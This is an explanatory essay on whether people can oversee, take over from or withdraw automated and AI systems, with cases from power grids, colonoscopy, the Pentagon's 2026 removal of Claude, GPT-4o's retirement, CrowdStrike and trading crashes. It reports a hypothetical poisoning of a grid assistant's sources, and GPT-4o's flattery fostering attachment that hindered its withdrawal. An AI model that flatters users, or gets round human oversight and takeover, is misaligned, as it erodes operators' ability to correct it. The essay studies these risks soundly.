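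AI that acts directly is easiest to find in small, fast and repetitive jobs. Chubu Electric, in Japan, uses a machine-learning model to help keep voltage steady on networks with a lot of solar power. The model identifies when to adjust the equipment, and the IEA reports that it needs 20% to 70% fewer adjustments than fixed rules did, depending on the region. It learned from data recorded every 30 seconds, a pace that leaves little time for a person to approve each adjustment. The Japanese trading company ITOCHU uses machine learning to plan when home batteries charge. In a trial with electricity companies, the batteries could deliver on average 91% of their maximum flexible power when needed. Neither system has much discretion, and both resemble Manheim and Homewood's example of fuel injection.

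This may change. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. He gives no figures for how many companies have moved AI into the control loop. He also has a commercial interest in the warning, because he runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial equipment.

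Sorting systems by who takes the final action can mislead, because the person who presses the button may not really be deciding anything. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator with an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. The engineer on shift, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it. The assistant had no permission to send commands, but its recommendation still led to the switching action. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Where this bias is strong, an AI system can gain much of the capacity to disrupt a grid while people still describe it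 as advisory.

Forecasts can also create dependence. Operators traditionally give each power line a fixed limit, based on the worst weather they expect. With dynamic line rating, they raise the limit when wind or cold air keeps the line cool, and AI can improve the weather forecasts they use to set it. The IEA says this can add roughly 15% to 30% to a line's capacity for most of the year. If a line with a fixed limit of 100 megawatts usually carries 120 and the forecasts fail, the operator can return to the fixed limit at once, without special skill. But if new factories have come to rely on the other 20 megawatts, some of them will have to use less power.

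### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The best-known test of manual fallback in a power grid was a cyberattack that did not involve AI. On 23 December 2015, attackers used remote access to cut the power at three Ukrainian distribution companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) reports that about 225,000 customers lost electricity. Lee co-wrote this analysis ten years before his warning about AI.

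The companies restored supply within about six hours. They could no longer rely on remote commands from their control rooms, so they sent crews to the substations. The crews switched the equipment to manual operation and closed the circuit breakers, which connect and disconnect lines. At one company, 30 substations had been off for about three hours.

The companies took much longer to return to normal. Zetter (2016), in *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid*, reported more than two months later that the control centres were still not fully operational and that workers had to operate some breakers by hand. Customers had electricity during those months because the companies could still run their networks, though more slowly and with more work. Losing the automated layer was therefore a burden the companies could bear, so *w* in the timing condition had not arrived.

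Some grids might not be able to do the same. Zetter pointed out that many American grid control systems had no manual backup, so crews there might have found it much harder to restore power. The Ukrainian crews had equipment they could work by hand, knew how to use it, and had a manageable number of places to visit.

The number of sites that crews may have to visit matters more as grids add small generators and batteries. A hypothetical company with 15 crews, each needing an hour to reach and restore a site, could restore 30 substations in two hours. Restoring 3,000 solar farms and battery sites would take the same crews 200 hours, or more than eight days of work around the clock. The company might not need every site to restore power, but it would have to know which ones to visit first. Lee reports that the group behind the Ukrainian attack struck distributed energy sites in Poland in December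 2025, which he calls the first major coordinated cyberattack of its kind. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that AI may make cyberattacks easier and more powerful.

People cannot take over some tasks by hand, such as directing a battery that responds in a fraction of a second or approving thousands of small voltage adjustments. A realistic fallback is simpler automation, such as the fixed rules that Chubu's model improved on, with people deciding when to switch to it. The company has to keep the old rules up to date and the old equipment working, even though it no longer needs either on an ordinary day.

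The Ukrainian dispatchers had lost remote control of their network, but they still understood it. Operators who have relied on AI for years to interpret the grid might lose both remote control and their understanding of the grid at once.

### Why the ability to take over fades

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper about factories, power plants and aircraft. Designers, she observed, tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people who do only this gradually become worse at it:

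- They lose physical skill. Someone who has not controlled a process for a long time overcorrects, then has to wait and see what each correction did.
- They lose knowledge, because people remember what they use. An operator who never tries a strategy also never finds out whether it works.
- They lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly does not have that half hour.
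- They stop paying attention. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens.

Operators usually have to take over from the machine when something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, because the designers probably did not foresee the situation.

In 1983 many people who supervised automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills" and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies her warning to computer security, where beginners have traditionally learned by scanning for weaknesses, sorting support tickets and reading logs. If AI does all of this, the industry loses the work that turns beginners into experts. A grid company that automated routine switching requests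 could deprive its trainees of practice in the same way. Because its experienced engineers would still be excellent, managers might not notice the problem until those engineers retired.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to intervene in them. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them regular practice on a simulator. She pointed out that people cannot simulate faults they have not foreseen.

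### Polish endoscopists and the people who supervise AI agents

There are no good measurements of whether AI is eroding grid operators' skills, but medicine has one suggestive study. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without.

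*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before their centres introduced an AI system, and in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be pure chance. Inexperience is also an unlikely explanation, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

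The study still can't establish that AI made the doctors worse. It was observational and compared two periods, between which other things may have changed. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose by about three-quarters, to 1,382 in the later period, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may miss more. Doctors using AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. AI may have made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost, but a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas could also explain the lower rate.

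Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, and nobody tested whether they would regain it with practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper on human oversight, cites the study as evidence that reliance on AI helps erode expertise. That claim is plausible, and the study is a good reason to investigate it, but it is weaker evidence than the citation suggests. A stronger test would randomly assign some operators to work with AI for a year and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI.

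AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, may cause more trouble than AI that only displays its output on a screen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do her own task while approving the agent's steps and anticipating their consequences, faster than she can read the material. After enough requests for approval, people stop looking closely at what they approve. The paper describes research in which experienced programmers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

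Diligence is hard to sustain when almost every recommendation is good. Suppose a grid engineer receives 200 AI recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. She will see a dangerous one about once every five shifts. Approving without checking saves her effort every time and rarely leads to harm. If the AI improves until she sees one dangerous recommendation a year, she is even less likely to catch it.

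Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train AI systems on human feedback, so careless approvals may shape the next system. Their remedies include pauses at important points, interfaces that help people regain their understanding of the situation, staff rotation, and training to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws together other people's research, some of it based on programmers' own accounts, so it does not measure how fast the damage occurs or how much these remedies would help.

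Competent overseers of a grid that uses AI also need to know both how to run the grid and how AI systems go wrong. An IEA survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using more AI. A company that hires data specialists for their knowledge of AI may still lack overseers who know how to run the grid.

### Four ways of dividing the work

People cannot attentively supervise everything, so an infrastructure company has to decide where it needs them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes four modes of oversight.

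| Mode | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing during routine operation; engineers set limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing or stabilising the grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Steady operation and predictive maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring or rearranging service after a failure |
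| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

If the engineer does nothing, an on-the-loop system continues to act, while an in-the-loop system waits. Waiting is safer when an action could do irreversible harm, but it doesn't help when a fault spreads faster than a person can respond. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore expect one grid to use several modes at once and to switch between them as conditions change.

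Bainbridge's problem returns in this scheme when routine operation gives way to a crisis. People do little during routine operation and then take over the hardest decisions, so they get the least practice at the work that matters most. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress and information overload impair human judgement in crises, and they call for substantial investment in simulation, exercises and operator experience. They don't test their conceptual scheme on a working grid. It is useful for deciding who should act, provided that the company separately checks whether those people can do so.

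Government agencies have reached similar conclusions. In December 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance sets out four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in safety and security practices.

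The agencies warn that operators may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. They want people to remain responsible for safety, and they advise against using large language models to make safety decisions in industrial plants. They also tell companies to include AI failures in their existing safety and emergency procedures, and to prefer designs that send data out to an AI system without giving it permanent access to their own systems. Such designs delay AI's capacity to control infrastructure, because an outside model that only receives data cannot operate a breaker.

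The guidance is voluntary, unlike the legal duties that the EU is introducing for AI in infrastructure. A company can also follow much of it only on paper. For example, it can name a responsible person and write a manual procedure without checking whether the night shift could carry it out.

### Proving that people can take over

A stricter proposal from the AI safety community, worked out mainly for chemical plants, would require an organisation to show that its staff could run the plant for 72 hours without AI while staying within agreed safety and quality limits. If regulators required this before AI ran a plant, the company would have to show that its staff could take over before it could come to depend on AI.

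Under the proposal, the company would specify in advance which events require staff to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice, such as corrupted sensor data or recommendations that make the plant unstable. The operator at the console would have permission to act at once, without waiting for the company's AI specialists. When the AI came back into use, it would at first only advise while people ran the plant, so that managers could compare its advice with the operators' decisions.

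A drill on a grid could measure:

- how many minutes the team takes to bring the grid within its normal limits without AI;
- how many mistakes it makes, and how many of them it catches;
- what share of the staff has done such a drill, including those who usually work at night;
- how long the team can keep going before it needs help.

Repeated drills would also help date *w*. Suppose a grid's emergency reserves last 60 minutes, and the team needs 30 minutes to take over in 2027, 45 in 2028 and 70 in 2029. People lost the ability to take over in time between the 2028 and 2029 drills. After the 2028 drill, the company could still have restored the missing training before takeovers became too slow. Without drills, it might not discover the problem until a blackout.

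Drills have limits. Staff who know the date will prepare, and managers may choose a mild day with plenty of spare capacity. A live drill can cause an outage, while a simulator leaves out whatever its designers did not anticipate. A sensible programme would probably simulate severe failures and run live drills for short, low-risk periods, with an outside observer and little notice.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what a drill with AI switched off would cost a grid, but a rough calculation with invented figures shows the main costs. Suppose a control room adds six people to its usual team for a 72-hour drill, at £60 per person per hour, and AI normally saves the company £5 million a year. The extra staff cost £25,920. Switching AI off for 72 hours, or 0.82% of the year, gives up about £41,000 in savings. The total is about £67,000, excluding any damage from mistakes.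 In practice, the savings would be the hardest figure to estimate. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* warns that benefits such as lower costs and better reliability are hard to quantify beyond individual case studies.

Passing the drill would cost much more than holding it. If the company had to keep 20 additional field engineers at £70,000 each, it would spend £1.4 million a year, about twenty times the cost of the drill. It would also have to maintain equipment that crews can operate by hand. Collingridge conceded that flexibility is expensive, and this expense is easiest to cut when the AI is working well. The proposal would therefore also need a rule for what happens when a company fails the drill. The company might have to retrain its staff before giving its AI system any new permissions, or withdraw some of the permissions the system already had.

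## Withdrawing an AI system that people rely on

Organisations that depend on AI rarely practise working without it, but some have had to because of a customer, a supplier or an accident. These cases give some idea of how disruptive withdrawal is. They also help test the claim that depending on a machine means being controlled by it. If the claim were true, the people who relied on the system would have been unable to give it up, or would have had to accept someone's terms to keep it.

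The best-documented case is the US defence department's removal of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, between February and October 2026.

### What the Pentagon used Claude for

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used versions built for national security work. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

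Much of the military's use of Claude went through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, operated by the defence technology company Palantir. In MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, the BBC's sources said that analysts gathered satellite images and drone footage in Maven and fed them to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the military had used Claude in its operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, described Claude as a key part of the American campaign in Iran.

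According to these accounts, Claude sorted information and made suggestions, and people made the decisions. Anthropic's terms also prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Claude may still have had more influence than its advisory role implies, because an officer who reads a one-page brief sees only what Claude kept in. There seems to be no published figure for how often anyone checked its suggestions against the raw material.

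### The order to stop

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop them as well. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the department couldn't do without Claude, even though the first implied that it had to get rid of it.

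Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the defence department and other agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

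The six months are good evidence that the department depended on Claude. Before the break, a senior official had told Axios that there would have to be "an orderly replacement", which the department would not have needed if it could have stopped using Claude without disruption.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, suspended access the same day, and the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department was already disabling Claude by then, so this instruction would have been more useful before the order.

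### Seven months to replace a model

The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News reported that she would consider exemptions only for mission-critical activities. An expert quoted in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

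Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, because Davies reissued her memo in April and the 180 days began again. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Other parts of the military moved faster. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that by 20 March a Marine Corps colonel had told them his service would not use Claude in Maven.

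A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but people then had to rework everything they had built around the old one. Many contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies buy from one another, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude.

It isn't clear when Claude left Maven. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said about 90% of the department's classified work had moved to other models and the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. Michael had taken part in the dispute and had reason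 to make the replacement look easy, while several of the BBC's sources were anonymous. Both accounts could be true if Maven's main functions had moved and other work had not.

On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and 39 days after the original deadline.

Those 220 days are better evidence of how long the department needed to replace Claude without disruption than of how quickly it could have stopped using it in an emergency. The department was free to keep using Claude in the meantime, and during a war it had good reason to. If Claude had started to suggest dangerously wrong targets in March, seven months would have been far too long to wait, and officers would have had to stop using it and do the work some other way. Nobody publicly tested how well they could have done that. In terms of the four abilities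 that make up oversight, the department showed that it could eventually replace the system, but not that it could stop it in time.

The department's losses are even harder to establish. Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so the difference may not reflect the loss of Claude. There seems to be no published estimate of what the rewiring cost or of any harm to military operations.

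The measures also harmed others. Trade associations told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Anthropic feared that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they all stood.

### What the courts allowed

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal. The cases went to different courts and had different outcomes.

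In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Her injunction neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from changing suppliers. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

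According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California ruling against the broader restrictions stands. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Two weeks later it announced an agreement offering government bodies a 40% discount on Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. By Anthropic's count, weekly users of its government product had increased about eightfold since February. The Pentagon's withdrawal has held so far, but the wider government ban has not, even though agencies had obeyed it much faster.

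The courts also considered whether Anthropic could have used Claude against the department. Michael had warned in a memo that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to do so. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. But the majority in Washington thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

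Separating the installed model from its successor makes these findings easier to reconcile. A supplier with no access to the copy its customer is running may still decide how to train the next one. The department can test and reject a new model, but that doesn't give it the model it wanted. A supplier's influence over a customer therefore grows as the installed model falls behind newer ones.

### Who had the leverage

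Anthropic made its service conditional on how the department used Claude, but had no technical way to enforce the conditions. The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a "critical capability". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Fortune (2026) that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. Michael disputed this in court, saying that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission whenever it wanted an exception.

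Whichever account is right, the department signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI rather than give in. Emerson's theory predicts this when the weaker side can find an alternative, though the alternative took several months to put into use. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, which a company intent on exploiting dependence would be unlikely to do.

The department's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from its attempt to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from every company that does business with the military. Lin found those measures unlawful. The department's own July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic feared losing billions. A hospital in a dispute with its AI supplier could not make a similar threat, so the Pentagon's success in leaving is weak evidence of how an ordinary customer would fare.

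Claude itself took no part in the bargaining. The department depended on it during a war, and the argument was still entirely between people.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users may also fight to keep a model that its supplier wants to remove. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Although the decision was OpenAI's alone and a replacement was available immediately, many users protested. Some had arranged their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth and described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

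OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded, although users protested again. On 29 January 2026 it announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still mean several hundred thousand people.

GPT-5 was an adequate substitute for most purposes, but not for people attached to a particular personality, however capable the new model was. Whether a workable alternative exists therefore depends partly on what people want from the system. OpenAI always had the final say, but paying users evidently had some leverage in August, when many complained at once and could cancel their subscriptions. They had less in February, after most people had moved on.

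This case comes closer than the Pentagon's to a machine influencing people in ways that make it hard to withdraw, because the model's own manner helped to create the attachment that protected it. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, so users may have wanted to keep the model partly for a trait that its developer regarded as a fault. Their attachment could protect GPT-4o without the model wanting to survive. A developer that finds a fault in a model that millions of people are fond of should expect some of them to oppose the remedy. Such opposition also makes withdrawal harder, but retiring the model gradually and with notice appears to reduce it.

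Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, is a weaker test because its outage of about 18 days came soon after its launch in June 2026. Customers had had little time to build anything around it and could presumably go back to what they had used before.

### Losing software without warning

The Pentagon and ChatGPT's users kept access to working computers and other AI models throughout. But on 19 July 2024, many organisations lost the use of their computers when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Windows computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted.

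Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But they included machines at airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete a file, often one machine at a time. CrowdStrike said that 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July, six days later. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion.

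Almost all of those computers could have worked for a day without Falcon. But CrowdStrike had built it so deep into Windows that when it failed, the computers failed too, and customers lost far more than the protection they were paying for. Similarly, if other equipment stops whenever an AI system does, a company that bases its withdrawal cost on how useful the system is may get much too low a figure. The grid company's forecasting program, for example, may save only a little fuel each day, but if the control-room software can't start without a forecast, the company could lose the use of its control room when it withdraws the program.

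Falcon had no aims, and the crash gave nobody the power to make demands. An airline could not have got its computers back by obeying CrowdStrike, which was already trying to repair them. The crash also weakened CrowdStrike. Its share price fell, and Delta sued it. Like electricity, Falcon is a counterexample to Butler's inference, but not a very comforting one, because the absence of a master did not make the losses any smaller.

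### Changing models and doing without AI

The Pentagon stopped using Claude but continued to use AI. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whoever supplied it, and his remedy was to use several. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), reports that GenAI.mil had reached more than 1.3 million users. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once.

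Having several suppliers makes each of them less powerful, as the second supplier did for the hospital. It gives no protection if all the models fail together, for instance because they share data centres or a weakness that an attacker has found. The department also still relies on Palantir's Maven platform, which stayed in place while the models inside it changed. Removing Claude tested whether the department could do without Anthropic, but not whether analysts could do without language models or the platform that supplies them.

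The CrowdStrike failure comes closer to such a test, because people had to work without their computers. Staff at some airports wrote boarding passes by hand, and some hospitals postponed operations that could wait. These measures got people through a few days at reduced capacity, and they relied on staff who still knew how to do the work on paper. The Pentagon could run a comparable test by having analysts sort several days of satellite images and drone footage with every language model switched off, then counting what they missed.

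## Automated trading: oversight added after dependence

The Pentagon took 220 days to replace Claude, but a fast automated system can do its damage in less than an hour, before anyone has worked out what is wrong.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), long before it became common. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but argued that if the machine works much faster than they do, they may understand what it did only after it has finished. Their criticism could then be correct but too late to change anything. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car.

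Wiener also saw that a working off switch may not help. A patient with locomotor ataxia has healthy muscles but can't stand up, because he can't sense the position of his body. Similarly, the people in charge of a fast machine may be able to stop it but not know that they should. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum production bankrupts its owner before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

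Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure beforehand that its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". This standard is hard to meet, but two failures in American stock markets suggest that a fast automatic stop can partly make up for a badly chosen purpose. The programs involved followed fixed rules and weren't modern AI, but they acted too fast for their supervisors to keep up.

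### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the fiftieth anniversary of Wiener's article, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The futures regulator (CFTC) and the securities regulator (SEC) investigated together. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. On that account, with all times in New York, the main events were:

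- *2:32 p.m.* A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its investments against a fall in the market. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time this took.
- *2:32 to 2:41.* High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, and soon wanted to sell.
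- *2:41 to 2:44.* These firms sold about 2,000 contracts while the fund's program was still selling. The E-Mini fell 3%.
- *2:45:13 to 2:45:27.* Buyers had largely withdrawn. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts, mostly by passing them back and forth, but added only about 200 to their own holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.
- *2:45:28.* An automatic control at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
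- *2:45 to 3:00.* Prices of many individual shares and funds went on collapsing, then recovered. The fund's program finished selling at about 2:51.

The program's purpose was close to Wiener's "colorful imitation" of the fund's real purpose, which was presumably to sell without driving the price down. Trading volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, but it also rises when computers pass the same contracts to one another. If 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next. If rapid reselling doubles the volume to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no new buyer has appeared.

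The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on this order, noting that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading and that other investors were selling too. But the order took only about 20 minutes, so a whole day's trading is a poor comparison. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. In that time, investors trading for longer-term reasons, including the fund, sold about 80,000 contracts, while similar investors bought only about 50,000. The fund's sales were therefore larger than the shortfall of about 30,000, but that doesn't prove that prices would have held without them.

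People also disagreed about how much blame high-frequency traders deserved. In a June 2010 survey, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors, found that these traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. They could still have made it worse by trading as usual in a market that was short of buyers.

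The exchange could stop the fall without anyone first settling any of this. IFM (2011) explains that the exchange's control, called stop logic, was meant to prevent a chain reaction of "stop-loss" orders, which sell automatically once the price drops far enough. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through, which gave buyers a chance to return. The regulators published their final findings 147 days later. In April 2015, Encyclopedia.pub recounts, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who had placed thousands of misleading E-Mini orders shortly before the crash.

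### When every firm has its own off switch

Automatic stopping worked differently for shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved unusually fast. This was sensible for each firm, since the sudden moves might have come from faulty data. But when many of them paused at once, few real offers to buy remained. Some trades took place at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers posted because the rules required them to quote something. A few shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

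The market had come to depend on these systems, and no people were ready to quote thousands of prices in their place. Any firm could easily withdraw its own system, but the market could not withstand many firms doing so at once. An exchange-wide pause differs in that it also stops sellers.

The damage was nevertheless limited. More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) says that no stock index futures trades were cancelled. A trader who had bought cheap shares and sold futures to balance the risk could therefore lose the shares and be left with only the futures. Reversal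 was incomplete and somewhat arbitrary even in a market, where reversing an action means changing records.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage firm in New Jersey, handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

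Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that notified Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg after the move. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation signal. The technician installing it missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

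When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the signal instead started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it now had to buy back.

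This was ataxia in Wiener's sense. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their main monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the messages as warnings, and nobody acted on them.

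Engineers then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which made matters worse by starting Power Peg on those as well. The decision was reasonable given what they believed, but they were diagnosing the fault while the router was still connected to the market. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect it.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several basic controls:

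- The router did not compare the orders it sent out with those it had received.
- No automatic control stopped trading when the whole firm had taken on too much risk.
- Knight did not require a second technician to check new software on the router.
- Staff had no adequate instructions for dealing with a serious malfunction.

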